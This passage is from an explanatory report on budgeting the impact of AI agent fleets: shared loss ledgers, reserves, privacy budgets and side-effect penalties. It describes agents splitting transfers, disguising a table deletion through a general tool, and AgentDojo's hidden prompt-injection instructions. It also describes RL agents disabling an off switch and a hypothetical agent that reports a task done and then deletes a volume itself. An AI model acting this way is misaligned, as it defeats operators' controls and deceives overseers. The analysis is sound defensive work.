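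The sixteen purchases lose less than half the limit on average, because each charge assumes a bad outcome. If the losses are independent, good outcomes partly offset bad ones, and the fleet could make about 28 purchases and still keep its total loss within $250,000 in 95% of cases. If every purchase loses the same share of its price, there is no such offset, and sixteen is the right number. Adding up the charges is therefore stricter than necessary for unrelated purchases but sensible when all the agents buy from the same supplier.

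Quantile charges handle rare disasters badly. Suppose an agent wants to delete a storage volume, and there is a 4% chance that the backup doesn't work and the company loses $100,000. The loss is zero in 96% of cases, so the 95th-percentile charge is also zero. Fifty agents could each delete such a volume without using any of the budget. Their expected total loss would be $200,000, and if the backups fail independently, there is a 32% chance that three or more fail and the loss exceeds $250,000.

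Bankers call this kind of quantile value-at-risk. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve researchers, instead uses expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. For the deletion, those cases are the 4% with a loss of $100,000 and another 1% with no loss, so the charge would be $80,000 and the budget would allow three deletions. For the $30,000 purchase, the charge would rise from 52% to nearly 60% of the price, and the budget would allow about 14 purchases instead of 16.

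Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that expected shortfall adds up more reliably, but they chose value-at-risk because operators know it and it takes little compute to simulate. Expected shortfall seems clearly better for a fleet that can delete things.

### From request to settlement

The gateway handles each request in five steps:

1. **Identify the action.** The gateway works out what kind of action the agent has requested from the tool, the address of the service and the format of the request. It ignores the agent's own description. If it can't tell which of several kinds applies, it assumes the most expensive one.
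2. **Price it.** A pricing service that the agent can't influence returns the charge.
3. **Check three ledgers.** Each ledger records how much of a budget the agents have already used or reserved. There is one for the agent, one for its workflow (the job it belongs to) and one for the organisation.
4. **Reserve or refuse.** If all three ledgers have room, the gateway reserves the charge in all of them. If any of them doesn't, it refuses the request.
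5. **Settle.** The gateway confirms or releases the reservation, as with model calls, and also returns the charge if the organisation later recovers the money.

Suppose the agent has $20,000 of budget left, its workflow has $40,000 and the organisation has $10,000. A purchase with a charge of $15,600 fits the agent's and the workflow's budgets but not the organisation's, so the gateway refuses it and leaves all three ledgers unchanged.

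Identifying the action correctly can be difficult. At Railway, deleting a volume was reversible through the dashboard but permanent through the API. A gateway that deducted the same amount from the loss budget for both would have deducted too much for the dashboard deletion or too little for the API deletion. It can distinguish the two by the request's destination.

Reserving and then confirming a charge in all three ledgers took a median of 2.6 microseconds on one machine with the ledgers held in memory. A real system would take longer because its ledgers would have to survive a crash and stay consistent across machines.

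*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a similar ledger with limits on irreversible actions and on "blast radius", a score for the damage an action could spread. These limits can only stay the same or shrink when an agent delegates work. But each ledger covers a single session, so fifty agents in separate sessions would have fifty ledgers.

### Fifty agents with and without a shared budget

The agents in the simulation are random processes, not language models. A day has 1,000 time steps, and at each step every agent has a 0.05% chance of proposing a purchase. For 50 of the steps, a supplier's price alert raises that chance to 5%. On average, the agents make about 24 purchases outside the alert and 125 during it. The median purchase is about $15,000, and every purchase is within its agent's cap and rate limit.

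Mohammadi and Bindschaedler ran each setup 300 times. With only the caps and rate limits, the fleet exceeded its $250,000 limit in every run and lost about $600,000 on average, 2.4 times the limit. With the shared budget and correct charges, it never exceeded the limit, which is consistent with a true overrun rate of up to 1.3%. Its average loss was about $120,000, or 0.48 times the limit, the same as in the sixteen-purchase example.

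They then varied the fleet size but kept the limit at $250,000. Without a shared budget, ten agents stayed within the limit, but 200 agents lost 9.7 times the limit and 1,000 lost 48 times the limit. With the shared budget, the loss stayed near 0.48 times the limit at every fleet size.

These multiples follow almost directly from the inputs. If the average purchase is about $16,000, losing a quarter of the price on 149 purchases comes to roughly $600,000. The figure for 1,000 agents is twenty times the figure for 50 because they make twenty times as many purchases. A real company with 1,000 purchasing agents would probably have a higher limit, or would divide the same purchases among more agents, so the multiple of 48 is not a forecast. The simulation does confirm that separate limits add up as a fleet grows.

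### Splitting, patience and late alarms

An attacker who controls some of the agents can try to evade a cap by splitting one large transfer into many small ones. In the simulation, the attacker tried to move $1.5 million this way. With only caps and rate limits, all of it went through, and the fleet's loss reached 3.9 times the limit. With the shared budget, $459,000 went through, no matter how finely the attacker split the transfer.

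Splitting a transfer into smaller ones doesn't help an attacker because the charge is a fixed share of the amount. Thirty transfers of $50,000 and 300 transfers of $5,000 both require $780,000 of budget. An operator could easily lose this protection by exempting small payments from the charge. If payments under $100 were exempt, an attacker could move any sum in pieces of $99.

Still, $459,000 is a large theft, and it also uses up budget that other agents need. Capping each agent at 5% of the budget reduced the theft to $200,000, and the organisation's limit held even against 40 colluding agents. But 5% is only $12,500, so the cap would also block an honest $30,000 purchase, which is charged at $15,600.

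Limits on workflows are less restrictive. In another test, one rogue workflow used up the shared budget, and the others completed only 48% of their work. When each workflow could use at most 60% of the budget, the others completed 89%.

A patient attacker can also wait for the budget to refill. In a test over three budget periods, 72% of a carefully paced attack got through. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler added a longer-term ledger with a limit of 1.5 times the daily tolerance, but it either stopped the fleet's work or made no difference. Routine purchases use about 85% of the daily budget, so they alone would exhaust a three-day ledger of that size during the second day. A longer-term limit has to leave room for normal work, which a patient attacker can also use.

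The simulation also included a circuit breaker, which monitors actual losses and halts the whole fleet when they reach the limit. When the breaker detected losses immediately, losses at the end of the day were 1.03 times the limit. They were 2.2 times the limit when detection was delayed by 50 steps, which was hardly better than having no breaker.

With instant information, the breaker arguably did better than the budget, because it let the fleet take on about twice as much risk. It overshot by only 3%, and an operator could prevent that by setting the threshold slightly lower. But a buyer usually finds out how much it can recover from a bad purchase only after trying, which could take weeks. Circuit breakers are therefore better suited to losses that show up at once, such as servers going down.

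### What happens in a burst

A budget equal to the tolerated loss didn't interfere with routine purchases before the burst. During the burst, it allowed 14% of the demand, equivalent to about 18 of the 125 purchases. Little or no budget remained afterward, so agents had to wait until the next refill to make routine purchases.

Changing the size of the budget mostly affected the burst. Half the budget still allowed 93% of routine purchases. A larger budget allowed more of the burst, but with twice the budget the fleet exceeded its loss limit in up to 33% of runs. Spending a full $500,000 budget loses about $240,000 on average, so ordinary variation often pushes the loss past $250,000.

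The risk of overdrawing rose mainly once the budget exceeded 1.5 times the tolerated loss. A full budget of $375,000 loses about $180,000 on average, which leaves a reasonable margin. An operator whose losses are independent could set the budget above the tolerated loss and admit more of a burst at little extra risk. If the losses are linked, the margin disappears. At a loss of 75% per purchase, the same budget would lose about $540,000.

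The budget limits a burst of purchases whether or not the burst is worthwhile. In the simulation, the price alert gives every agent a good reason to buy at once, and the gateway still refuses 86% of the demand. If the price rise is real, the company pays more for those parts later or runs short of them. The simulation doesn't estimate these costs, so it can't show whether the budget saves the company more than it costs.

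The gateway can ration its budget before the money runs out. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest dropping low-value requests first, cancelling old reservations and using a stricter percentile as the budget shrinks. Moving from the 95th to the 99th percentile would raise the charge on a $30,000 purchase from $15,600 to about $19,300. This would keep some budget for later work but admit even less of the burst.

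The other remedy is to let someone approve purchases after the budget is exhausted. The gateway charges these purchases to a separate exception account and leaves the ordinary budget unchanged, so the records show which risks a person chose to take. With up to 50 approvals per day, 93% of the work after the burst went through, and exposure rose by $75,000. Total losses would still average less than $250,000, because purchases charged to the ordinary budget lose only about $120,000.

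This is a promising result, but the test could not have shown an increase in overdrafts, because the simulation counts only unapproved losses as overdrafts. The simulation also assumes that the approver makes good decisions. Fifty approvals a day is a lot for one person, and Anthropic's users paid less attention to each request as requests piled up.

### When the charges are wrong

The ledger enforces whatever charges it receives. If they are too low, the fleet can overdraw its real limit while every ledger still shows that it is within budget:

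| Problem | Runs in which the fleet overdrew |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Every charge is half what it should be | 32% |
| Attackers pass off final transfers as refundable | 77% |
| A shared event cuts recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| The same event, with higher charges after 5 steps | 39% |
| The same event, with higher charges after 10 steps | No better than without them |

Halving every charge has the same effect as doubling the budget, so the two overdraft rates (32% and 33%) nearly match. Charges that are too high are safer but block useful purchases. At four times the right level, the fleet carried out only 5% of its proposed purchases by value. An operator would soon notice these refusals, but charges that are too low go unnoticed until losses occur. When the right charge is uncertain, it is better to start high and reduce it as evidence comes in.

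Colluding agents in the simulation moved $1.0 million instead of $459,000 by labelling final transfers as refundable. The gateway should prevent this by identifying each action itself rather than relying on the agent's label. The simulation shows what happens if that fails, but not how easily an attacker could fool a real gateway.

An operator could avoid the problem by charging the full price of every transaction to the budget, whether or not it is refundable, but the fleet would then do less business. In a test with a mix of refundable and final transactions, a budget with separate charges for each type let the fleet do 1.8 times as much business as a cap on full prices, and 1.7 times as much as the best cap that used one charge for everything. The advantage over a simple cap fell to 1.2 times when the types were more alike. Separate charges are therefore worth the extra risk only if the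 types differ a lot and the gateway can identify them reliably.

Losses with a common cause are the hardest problem. Suppose the supplier in the worked example goes bankrupt, and each buyer loses 75% of the price instead of 25%. The sixteen purchases then lose $360,000, but the ledger has charged only $249,600. The charges cover many purchases going badly at once, as long as each loses no more than about 52% of its price, but they don't cover an event that makes much larger losses normal.

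Raising the charges during the event works only if the pricing service reacts almost immediately. During the burst, the fleet proposes about 2.5 purchases per step. At an average price of $16,000, these purchases use up about $21,000 of budget per step, so even a full budget lasts only 12 steps. By the tenth step, the agents have usually spent most of what was left.

A rate limit on the whole fleet would give the pricing service more time. If the gateway allowed one purchase every two steps, the fleet would use only about $42,000 of budget in ten steps. The limit would again cause delays. If the 1,000 steps represent an eight-hour day, 125 urgent purchases would take two hours. The simulation didn't include a rate limit for the fleet, but these estimates suggest that an impact budget with uncertain prices still needs one.

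### Why a bigger fleet doesn't dilute a shared event

Insurers can usually rely on independent losses averaging out over many customers. Nagaraj and Lee prove that a fleet's independent losses also average out, but that losses from a shock that hits all its agents at once do not.

Take a very large fleet whose agents each make one $30,000 purchase a day. On a normal day, the average loss per purchase is very close to $7,500. Now suppose that on 2% of days a shared event raises it to $22,500. The worst 5% of days then consist of the 2% with the event and another 3% without it. Their average loss per purchase is:

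(2 × $22,500 + 3 × $7,500) ÷ 5 = $13,500

The shared event keeps this figure at or above $13,500, however many agents there are. Without it, the figure would fall towards $7,500 as the fleet grew.

A flaw in a model that all the agents use would have the same effect as the bankrupt supplier. Using several models reduces this risk, but Nagaraj and Lee show that it doesn't eliminate it. Agents with different models can still fail together if they rely more on each other's behaviour when conditions are bad.

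There is some evidence that language models follow each other. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had large groups of agents recommend unfamiliar songs. When the agents could see how often others had recommended each song, they generally followed the crowd far more than people do and were less able to correct a bad collective choice. Recommending a song costs nothing, so agents might be more careful with a company's money.

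Agents can also act at the same time without observing each other. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) explains that agents sharing a limited resource tend to overload it if they reason in the same way about the same history. If each agent instead chooses independently at random, the number of overloads is predictable. Adding random delays to the purchasing agents could therefore spread out a burst, but it wouldn't reduce the total they try to buy.

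Even insurers find events of this kind difficult to price. A hurricane has a name, a date and a measurable strength, but *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) points out that a fault in a widely used model may have no outside trigger and no obvious scale of severity. A pricing service that must detect such an event within a few minutes faces the same difficulty.

### Evidence from recorded agent runs

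Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks to check that real agents respond alike to shared circumstances. They looked for calls that pay, refund, delete, update, send or create something, which made up 22% of all tool calls. They concluded that shared triggers are "the common case", which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports.

The first benchmark, τ-bench, tests customer-service agents for a shop and an airline. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler treated repeated runs of the same task as a fleet whose agents all face the same situation. They shuffled the effects among the tasks to estimate how often runs would agree by chance. The real runs agreed far more often than chance, by up to 198 standard deviations.

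But agreement is built into these tasks, because Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, wrote each one so that only one final database state is correct. Two agents that both handle the same return properly have to make the same change. The 198 also measures how unlikely the agreement is to be chance, which depends on the number of runs as well as on how closely they agree. In the original tests, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt but only about 25% on all eight attempts, so even the same agent often behaved differently on the same task.

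The second benchmark is more relevant, because its agents have different tasks but encounter the same hostile instruction. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives agents access to simulated email, chat, travel and banking services and hides instructions in the data they read, such as an order to send a link to a colleague. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 35 of these instructions with at least 20 runs each. On average, 84% of the runs with a given instruction had the same kind of effect, and the lowest share for any instruction was 48%.

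This doesn't mean that 84% of the agents obeyed the attacker. In the original tests, attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases. Some of the matching effects may have come from the users' own requests, since sending an email has the same kind of effect whether the agent does it for its user or for an attacker. The models are also from 2024, and newer ones resist these attacks much better.

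The July intrusion is probably better evidence that agents can act together on a large scale, although those agents were also communicating.

The recorded runs also do not cover the case in which the budget fails. They involve agents that take similar actions at the same time, which the budget handles by adding up every charge and stopping at the limit. The budget fails when the losses from those actions are all much larger than expected, and the benchmarks contain no information about how much money anyone could recover.

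### Finding real prices

In the simulation, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler chose how much money buyers would recover and calculated the correct charge from that. The absence of overdrafts therefore applies to an operator who already knows the full range of losses. A real operator would have to estimate it from past purchases. Two hundred purchases would include only about ten losses above the 95th percentile, and perhaps none from a supplier's bankruptcy, the case that matters most.

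Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest starting with a deliberately high charge, testing it on past records and extreme scenarios, and correcting it as real losses come in. This should work reasonably well for refunds and supplier orders, which are frequent and have clear amounts. It would work much worse for deleting a production database, because few companies have enough such accidents to learn from.

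The simulation may overstate how much work the budget prevents, because it never returns unused charges, even when the buyer has recovered most of the money. If the gateway returned them during the day, the sixteen purchases would eventually free up about $130,000, enough for eight more. The refunds would come too late to help during a 24-minute burst, but they could shorten the wait afterwards.

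The simulation also can't show how a language model would react to a refusal. A simulated agent loses the purchase, but a real one might order less, ask a person, or look for a route that avoids the gateway.

Some harms also have no natural dollar price. An agent that emails a customer list to a stranger, for example, has spent no money. For such cases, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest separate budgets for money, data, availability and legal exposure, with a charge against each. An operator would then not have to put a dollar value on a leaked record, but would still have to decide how many leaked records to tolerate in a day.

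## Other units for impact: insurance reserves, privacy loss and lost options

Dollars work well for measuring purchases, but a leaked customer record or a deleted test database has no market price. Researchers have tried several other units, including the reserve an insurer would hold against an action, how much a statistic reveals about one person, and the options an action closes off. For each unit, an operator needs to know who supplies the number, whether the amounts can be added together, and how an agent could make a harmful action appear low-impact.

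### A reserve for every action

Insurers set money aside, called a reserve, to pay possible claims. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, does the same for each action an agent proposes:

1. **Quote.** The gateway puts the request into a standard form and picks a safe alternative. It estimates how much more the requested action could lose than the alternative, then adds a safety margin. The result is the reserve.
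2. **Bind.** If the reserve fits the remaining budget, the gateway deducts it and issues a signed permit. The permit names the exact action, the largest reserve for which it is valid, the state of the data at the time of the quote, and an expiry time. If the reserve doesn't fit, the gateway carries out the safe alternative or asks a person.
3. **Commit.** A separate program checks the permit and carries out the action. If the data has changed, or the action would now need a larger reserve than the permit allows, the permit is void.

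Suppose an agent asks to delete a database table that nobody seems to use. The agent has no credentials of its own, so it needs a permit to act. The safe alternative is a log entry describing the proposed deletion. If another program writes to the table after the quote, the permit no longer matches the data and the deletion doesn't run. Chen acknowledges that the scheme can't protect against stolen credentials, so it would not have stopped the PocketOS agent, which found a token in a file.

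Reading, adding new records and making small payments need no reserve. An agent can do these things without limit under this budget, so an operator still needs limits on call count and call rate.

Setting a reserve for each action can also limit the chance that total losses exceed total reserves. Suppose an agent takes at most 100 priced actions and the operator accepts a 5% chance of this happening. Each reserve may then fall short in only 5% ÷ 100 = 0.05% of cases. Total losses can exceed total reserves only if at least one reserve falls short, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is 5%, even if the losses are linked.

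This rule handles rare disasters better than the purchasing fleet's charge at the 95th percentile. In the earlier example, deleting a volume had a 4% chance of losing $100,000, and the charge was zero. A reserve that must cover the loss in 99.95% of cases would be the full $100,000. But an operator would need about 2,000 past cases to expect one loss above the 99.95th percentile, and few companies have records of 2,000 similar deletions.

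### What the reserves achieved in tests

Chen tested the scheme in four settings and recorded the budget at which the gateway let through half of the agents' priced actions, in most settings weighted by risk:

| Setting | Budget needed, in reserve units |
|---|---|
| Simulated refunds | 289 |
| Recorded retail customer service | 576 |
| Recorded airline customer service | 1,014 |
| Database changes | 6,457 |

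Chen argues that the budget rises with how hard it is to undo the worst actions in each setting. That is plausible, but the reserves come from Chen's own loss models, so the 22-fold range does not measure real risk.

The refund simulation gives the best evidence that pricing helps, and it also counts the cost of refusing legitimate refunds. A fixed cap on each action let through 75% of the agents' authority, with an average loss of $287, while a reserve budget of 700 let through 77%, with an average loss of $147. Pricing roughly halved the loss without blocking more work, though the simulation had only five scenarios.

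In the database test, one action uses far more of the budget than the others. Chen replayed 360 recorded runs under different budgets. At 6,250, no agent destroyed a table, and the average loss was $227. At 6,500, 53% of the runs included a destructive action, and the average loss rose to $947. The budget works almost like an on/off switch because an operator who sets it high enough for one deletion has in effect approved that deletion.

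In a live test, three language models worked on a real database with a budget of 500, and none caused a loss in 30 runs. This was nearly certain in advance, since the harmful actions needed reserves of more than 5,000. The models' behavior after a refusal is more informative. They proposed an average of 1.0 to 2.4 further priced actions, depending on the model and task. The simulated purchasing agents couldn't provide this kind of evidence, but three models and two tasks are too few to predict how agents behave in general.

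### Splitting and disguising an action

Chen also looked for ways an agent could cause the same harm with a smaller reserve. In one test, a $500 refund needed a reserve of $675, but payments of up to $50 needed none, so an agent could avoid the reserve by issuing ten $50 coupons.

The fix was to charge for the total paid by one merchant to one customer over a period:

reserve = 1.5 × (total paid − $50), or zero if the total is below $50

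Ten coupons now need the same $675 as the single refund. With a budget of $500, the gateway refuses all ten if it evaluates them together. If the agent sends them one at a time and the gateway has no information that more are coming, the first uses none of the budget and the next six use $75 each. Seven coupons, together worth $350, would get through before the budget ran out.

Counting by customer also leaves the total paid across customers unlimited. In the product recall described earlier, 120 customers could each receive $40 without using any of the budget. This allows a burst of legitimate refunds, but an agent that has gone wrong could also pay $40 to each of 10,000 customers. An operator would need a separate limit on the total.

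An agent can also disguise what it is doing. In another test, the agent sent a command to delete a table through a general-purpose database tool. The gateway treated the request as an ordinary outside commitment, counted it as 230 units instead of 1,000, and allowed it under a budget of 500. Reading the command before assigning its units solved the problem, but only for the commands that Chen had included.

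Chen proposes a separate budget for reading data but leaves to future work how much each read should count against it. A precise measure already exists for one kind of disclosure.

### Privacy loss as a budget

Differential privacy is a method for publishing statistics about a group while limiting what anyone can learn about any one member. A program adds random noise to each statistic, so that the published value would be almost as likely without that member's data.

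The number ε (epsilon) says how close "almost" is. For every possible set of answers:

|ln(probability with the person's data ÷ probability without it)| ≤ ε

A smaller ε means more privacy. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a dataset includes a certain person. The table shows how confident the observer could become in the worst case:

| Total ε | Highest possible confidence |
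|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% |
| 0.2 | 55% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 4 | 98% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

Privacy losses add up, so two answers with ε = 0.1 each have a combined loss of at most 0.2. A privacy budget caps the total loss.

*Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies such a budget to a draft web standard for measuring advertising. The standard lets advertisers learn how many people saw an ad and later bought something, without tracking individuals. Each browser keeps its own record of privacy loss and sends an empty report when the budget runs out.

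In one of their examples, a person sees a shoe ad on a news site and later buys shoes. The shop requests a report with a maximum privacy loss of 0.2. The purchase has half the maximum value the report allows, so the browser deducts only 0.1 from the shop's budget. An advertising company requests a similar report, and the browser deducts 0.1 from that company's budget too. Each company's budget falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and a limit shared by all companies falls from 4 to 3.8. If the person had not seen a relevant ad, the browser would have deducted nothing for either report.

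This measure has a firmer basis than a reserve, because the browser can calculate privacy loss from the noise and the user's data instead of predicting it from past accidents. Someone still has to choose the budget. The main tests used a shared limit of 8 per device per day, which gives a weak guarantee in the worst case, as the table shows.

ε is useful for agents only when a tool returns noisy statistics. An agent that emails a customer's file to a stranger adds no noise, so no finite ε describes the loss. The operator would have to count the records or people exposed instead.

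### Why limits on calls and speed don't protect privacy well

Giving each company its own privacy budget isn't enough to protect privacy, even if the companies don't cooperate. Suppose many companies take a first measurement, and each asks a follow-up question only if the result is high. If it is, the follow-up questions use up the limit the companies share. A newcomer whose question is refused can then infer that the result was probably high. Tholoniat and colleagues prove that this extra leakage can grow in proportion to the number of companies, so they recommend relying on the shared limit for privacy.

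An attacker can use up a shared limit on purpose. If the limit is 8 and each site may use 1, a malicious page can use it all up in a single visit by sending the visitor through eight fake sites. Honest advertisers then get empty reports.

Limiting the number of calls works poorly because most calls cause no privacy loss. Many ads never lead to a purchase, and many purchases don't follow an ad. A call limit still counts these harmless requests, and a site can't know in advance which ones will be harmless. The limit either blocks honest sites or is loose enough for attackers to stay under it.

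A limit on how fast anyone can spend the budget stops sudden attacks, but an attacker can spend slowly, for example while a page stays open in a browser tab. Measuring over a longer period catches more of these slow attacks but gives attackers another limit to exhaust. A strict rate limit also hurts small advertisers, who may have good reason to spend their whole budget in one burst.

Big Bird instead ties budget use to user actions. It has one quota for each site that shows ads and another for each site where people buy things. After each action, such as a click, at most two or three new sites can start using quotas. An attacker can register thousands of domains cheaply, but can't easily get people to click thousands of times. An honest shop can still use its full budget at once.

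Tholoniat and colleagues tested this on advertising data from 1.4 million reconstructed devices, with simulated attackers who controlled fake sites and received the traffic of the ten busiest real ones. The figures are the median error in honest advertisers' measurements:

| Protection | No attack | Attacker with limited knowledge | Attacker who knows every remaining quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared limit only | 5.2% | 48% | 48% |
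| Shared limit with Big Bird's quotas | 5.2% | 5.5% | 28.6% |

The quotas almost completely stop the first attacker. The second attacker is a deliberate worst case, and limiting each click to one new site reduces its effect to 10% or less. But that limit could break ordinary visits that involve a redirect.

The error also depends on the size of the quotas. When each ad site had a quota of 0.5 instead of 2, the error was 14.0% even without an attack. With a quota of 5, the first attacker raised the error to about 20%.

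A fleet of agents could use the same idea, with a person's request in place of the click. Each request might let only a few new sub-agents or services draw on the budget, so an agent couldn't get a larger allowance by opening more sessions. Tholoniat and colleagues did not test this.

### Counting lost options

Before language-model agents were common, researchers tried to measure side effects in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by collecting rewards. For example, they wanted an agent to carry a box across a room without breaking a vase, even if nobody had mentioned the vase. They generally reduced the agent's reward by a penalty based on how much the agent had changed the world compared with a baseline.

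Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how many states of the world the agent can no longer reach:

relative reachability = average over all states x of max(R(baseline, x) − R(current, x), 0)

Here R(a, x) is how easily the agent can reach state x from state a. In the simplest version, where nothing is random, it is 1 if the agent can reach x at all and 0 if it can't.

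Suppose a server holds two databases without backups. There are four possible states, because each database either exists or doesn't:

| Action | States the agent can still reach | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Delete nothing | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| Delete one database | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| Delete both | 1 of 4 | 0.75 |

An older measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline. It would give the maximum penalty of 1 for deleting either database or both, so an agent that had deleted the first would have no reason to spare the second.

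Relative reachability improves on this, but it penalizes each further deletion less than the last. In the example, each deletion halves the number of reachable states, so with ten databases the first deletion adds a penalty of 0.5, the second 0.25 and the tenth about 0.001. These penalties add up correctly to the total, but an operator who wants to stop a runaway loop needs penalties that grow with each deletion. The measure also gives a worthless database the same weight as a vital one unless someone assigns weights to the states.

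Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues proposed in 2019, measures the effect on a set of goals instead. Krakovna and colleagues write it as:

attainable utility penalty = average over all goals g of |V(baseline, g) − V(current, g)|

V(a, g) is the most the agent could achieve on goal g from state a. Suppose there are ten goals, each worth 1 if the agent can achieve it, and eight of them need the first database while two need the second. The penalty is 0.8 for deleting the first and 0.2 for deleting the second. The penalty can therefore reflect how important each database is, but only if the designer chooses goals that capture this. If none of the goals used the customer database, deleting it would carry no penalty.

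Because of the vertical bars, the penalty also applies when an agent makes some goals easier to achieve. Krakovna and colleagues found a reason to keep this feature. With one baseline, the versions that counted only losses led the agent to disable its off switch, while those that counted every change did not.

### Choosing a baseline

Both measures depend on the state the agent's result is compared with, and each obvious choice can reward bad behaviour:

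- **The starting state.** In a simulated restaurant, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. The agent takes the sushi off the belt, because eating it would change the world from how it was at the start.
- **What would have happened if the agent had never acted.** A vase is about to fall off a belt, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because without the agent it would have broken.
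- **What would have happened if the agent had skipped only its last action.** This removes both problems in the tests. But if the agent is driving a car on a winding road, skipping an action means a crash, so spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty.

The second problem could easily affect agents that manage data. An agent asked to cancel the scheduled deletion of a storage volume could cancel it, report success, and then delete the volume itself so that the result matches what would have happened without the agent.

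In small grid worlds, both measures avoided the known problems when Krakovna and colleagues used the third baseline. But the exact calculation compares every pair of states. A system with only 30 independent on/off settings has over a billion states, and a company's servers have far more. The penalty's weight relative to the reward is also hard to set. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true goals, but nobody can measure those goals directly in ordinary use.

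*Low impact agency* (2023), a review, treats both measures as one family and describes a variant that rewards an agent for preserving its ability to do future tasks. The review's version of attainable utility divides the penalty by what the agent could achieve by doing nothing, so multiplying every score by ten wouldn't change the penalty.

The 2026 schemes for language-model agents keep the idea of a baseline but avoid the calculation. Chen compares each action with a fixed safe alternative, such as a log entry. Sahoo, whose irreversibility budget for military drones appeared earlier, scores every action in advance and cites research on safe exploration in reinforcement learning as the budget's origin.

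### Fixed scores and probability limits

Fixed scores are easy to use. In Sahoo's scheme, developers build the scoring into the agent's tools, the agency that buys the system checks the scores, and a commander sets the budget for each mission. The agent must also present its planned actions and the budget they would use.

As written, the scheme checks the total only after each action, so a drone that has used 4.9 of its 5.0 budget could still take an action scored at 1.0. The most serious actions probably need individual approval too, because the budget alone would allow several of them before the drone had to stop and ask.

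Sahoo warns that an enemy could use false sensor data to push the drones into a restricted mode without attacking them. In the worked example, a drone that registers a false target as real keeps repositioning itself and sending reports, which uses up budget. The example is fictional, and the scores have not been tested against real outcomes.

Another simple approach is to limit the probability that an action breaks a rule. An operator could use this limit as one of the execution budgets that *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* attaches to each level of an agent's autonomy. It matters a great deal whether the limit applies to each action or to all actions combined.

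Suppose a gateway allows any action with at most a 1% chance of causing a violation. If an agent takes 100 independent actions at that limit, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%. After 500 actions it is over 99%. The gateway checks each action but doesn't limit their combined risk, just as a per-call cap on payments doesn't limit total spending.

The agent can also split a risky change. A change with a 4% chance of a violation fails the check, but five steps with a 0.8% chance each would pass.

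A cumulative budget adds up each action's probability of a violation. A total of 5% would allow five actions at 1% each, or 500 at 0.01% each, and keep the chance of any violation at or below 5%. Chen's guarantee works this way. The period still matters, because a 5% budget that refills every day allows a 23% chance of a violation over five independent days.

A limit on probability alone also doesn't account for the size of the harm. A 1% limit would allow a 0.9% chance of losing the main database but block a 2% chance of sending a duplicate email. A probability limit is therefore most useful when the violations are about equally serious, or when any violation is unacceptable.

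### One budget or several

A single number is defensible when the organisation would accept more of one harm in exchange for less of another. Refunds and supplier orders are a good example because both cost the same company money, so a dollar saved on one makes up for a dollar lost on the other.

A single dollar budget for different harms is much harder to defend when the harms fall on different people. Suppose a company gives an agent a daily budget of $250,000 and deducts $50 for each customer record that leaks. On a day without purchases, the agent could leak 5,000 records and stay within the budget. The $50 might cover the company's legal costs, but the customers whose records leaked get nothing from the money saved on purchases.

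The harms also differ in how people can recover from them:

| Harm | Possible unit | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Dollars the organisation is unlikely to get back | A refund or resale can restore part of the budget |
| Data exposure | People whose records left the system, or ε for noisy statistics | Nobody can reliably undo a disclosure |
| Availability | Minutes of downtime, multiplied by the number of users affected | Service can return, but the lost time can't |

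Separate budgets are better here, and one action may have to draw on several of them. Deleting a volume that the company can restore within 48 hours may cause no data loss, but it could still use up the whole allowance for downtime. The gateway should let an action through only if every affected budget has enough left to cover it.

Separate budgets have two drawbacks. First, on the worst day the operator takes the full loss from every budget, so an operator who could survive any one of these losses but not all of them together needs lower limits. Second, an agent that uses up one budget during a burst of work can't draw on another that is unused. During a product recall, the refund agent may use up its refund budget while the data budget remains untouched. This is right if the organisation doesn't want to trade privacy for refunds, but a person then has to approve the extra payments.

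An operator can still watch a single figure, the smallest share left in any budget. If 60% of the money budget, 10% of the data budget and 80% of the downtime budget are left, the figure is 10%. Sahoo uses the same rule to combine six measures of human control, one of which is the share of the irreversibility budget that remains. Reporting the lowest share requires no exchange rate between dollars and leaked records, and it draws attention to the budget closest to running out.

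Human attention may need a budget as well. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) proposes basing coding agents' freedom on separate budgets for cost, reliability and reviewers' time, but reports no experiments. Budgeting reviewers' time is sensible because most of these schemes send an action to a person when a budget runs out. If 100 agents each reach a limit twice a day, someone has to answer 200 requests, which takes ten hours at three minutes each.

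## Trading algorithms: a law that requires all three limits

Impact is easier to measure in stock trading than in most agent work, because every order states a quantity and the shares have a market price. For more than a decade, regulators have required firms to limit their automated trading. Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022 both had limits when their systems sent huge mistaken orders, but each firm had left out or disconnected the most important one.

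### What the European rule requires

Article 15 of EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589, in the chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems*, lists the checks that an investment firm must run on orders before they reach an exchange. Most of them have a counterpart among the limits for agents:

| Control | What it limits | Counterpart for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum order value and volume | The size of one order | Per-call cap |
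| Maximum message limit | How many orders a firm sends, changes or cancels | Rate limit |
| Execution throttle | How many times a trading strategy runs | Call-count limit |
| Market and credit risk limits | The firm's exposure to losses | Impact budget |

Firms also need price collars, which block orders priced outside a set range.

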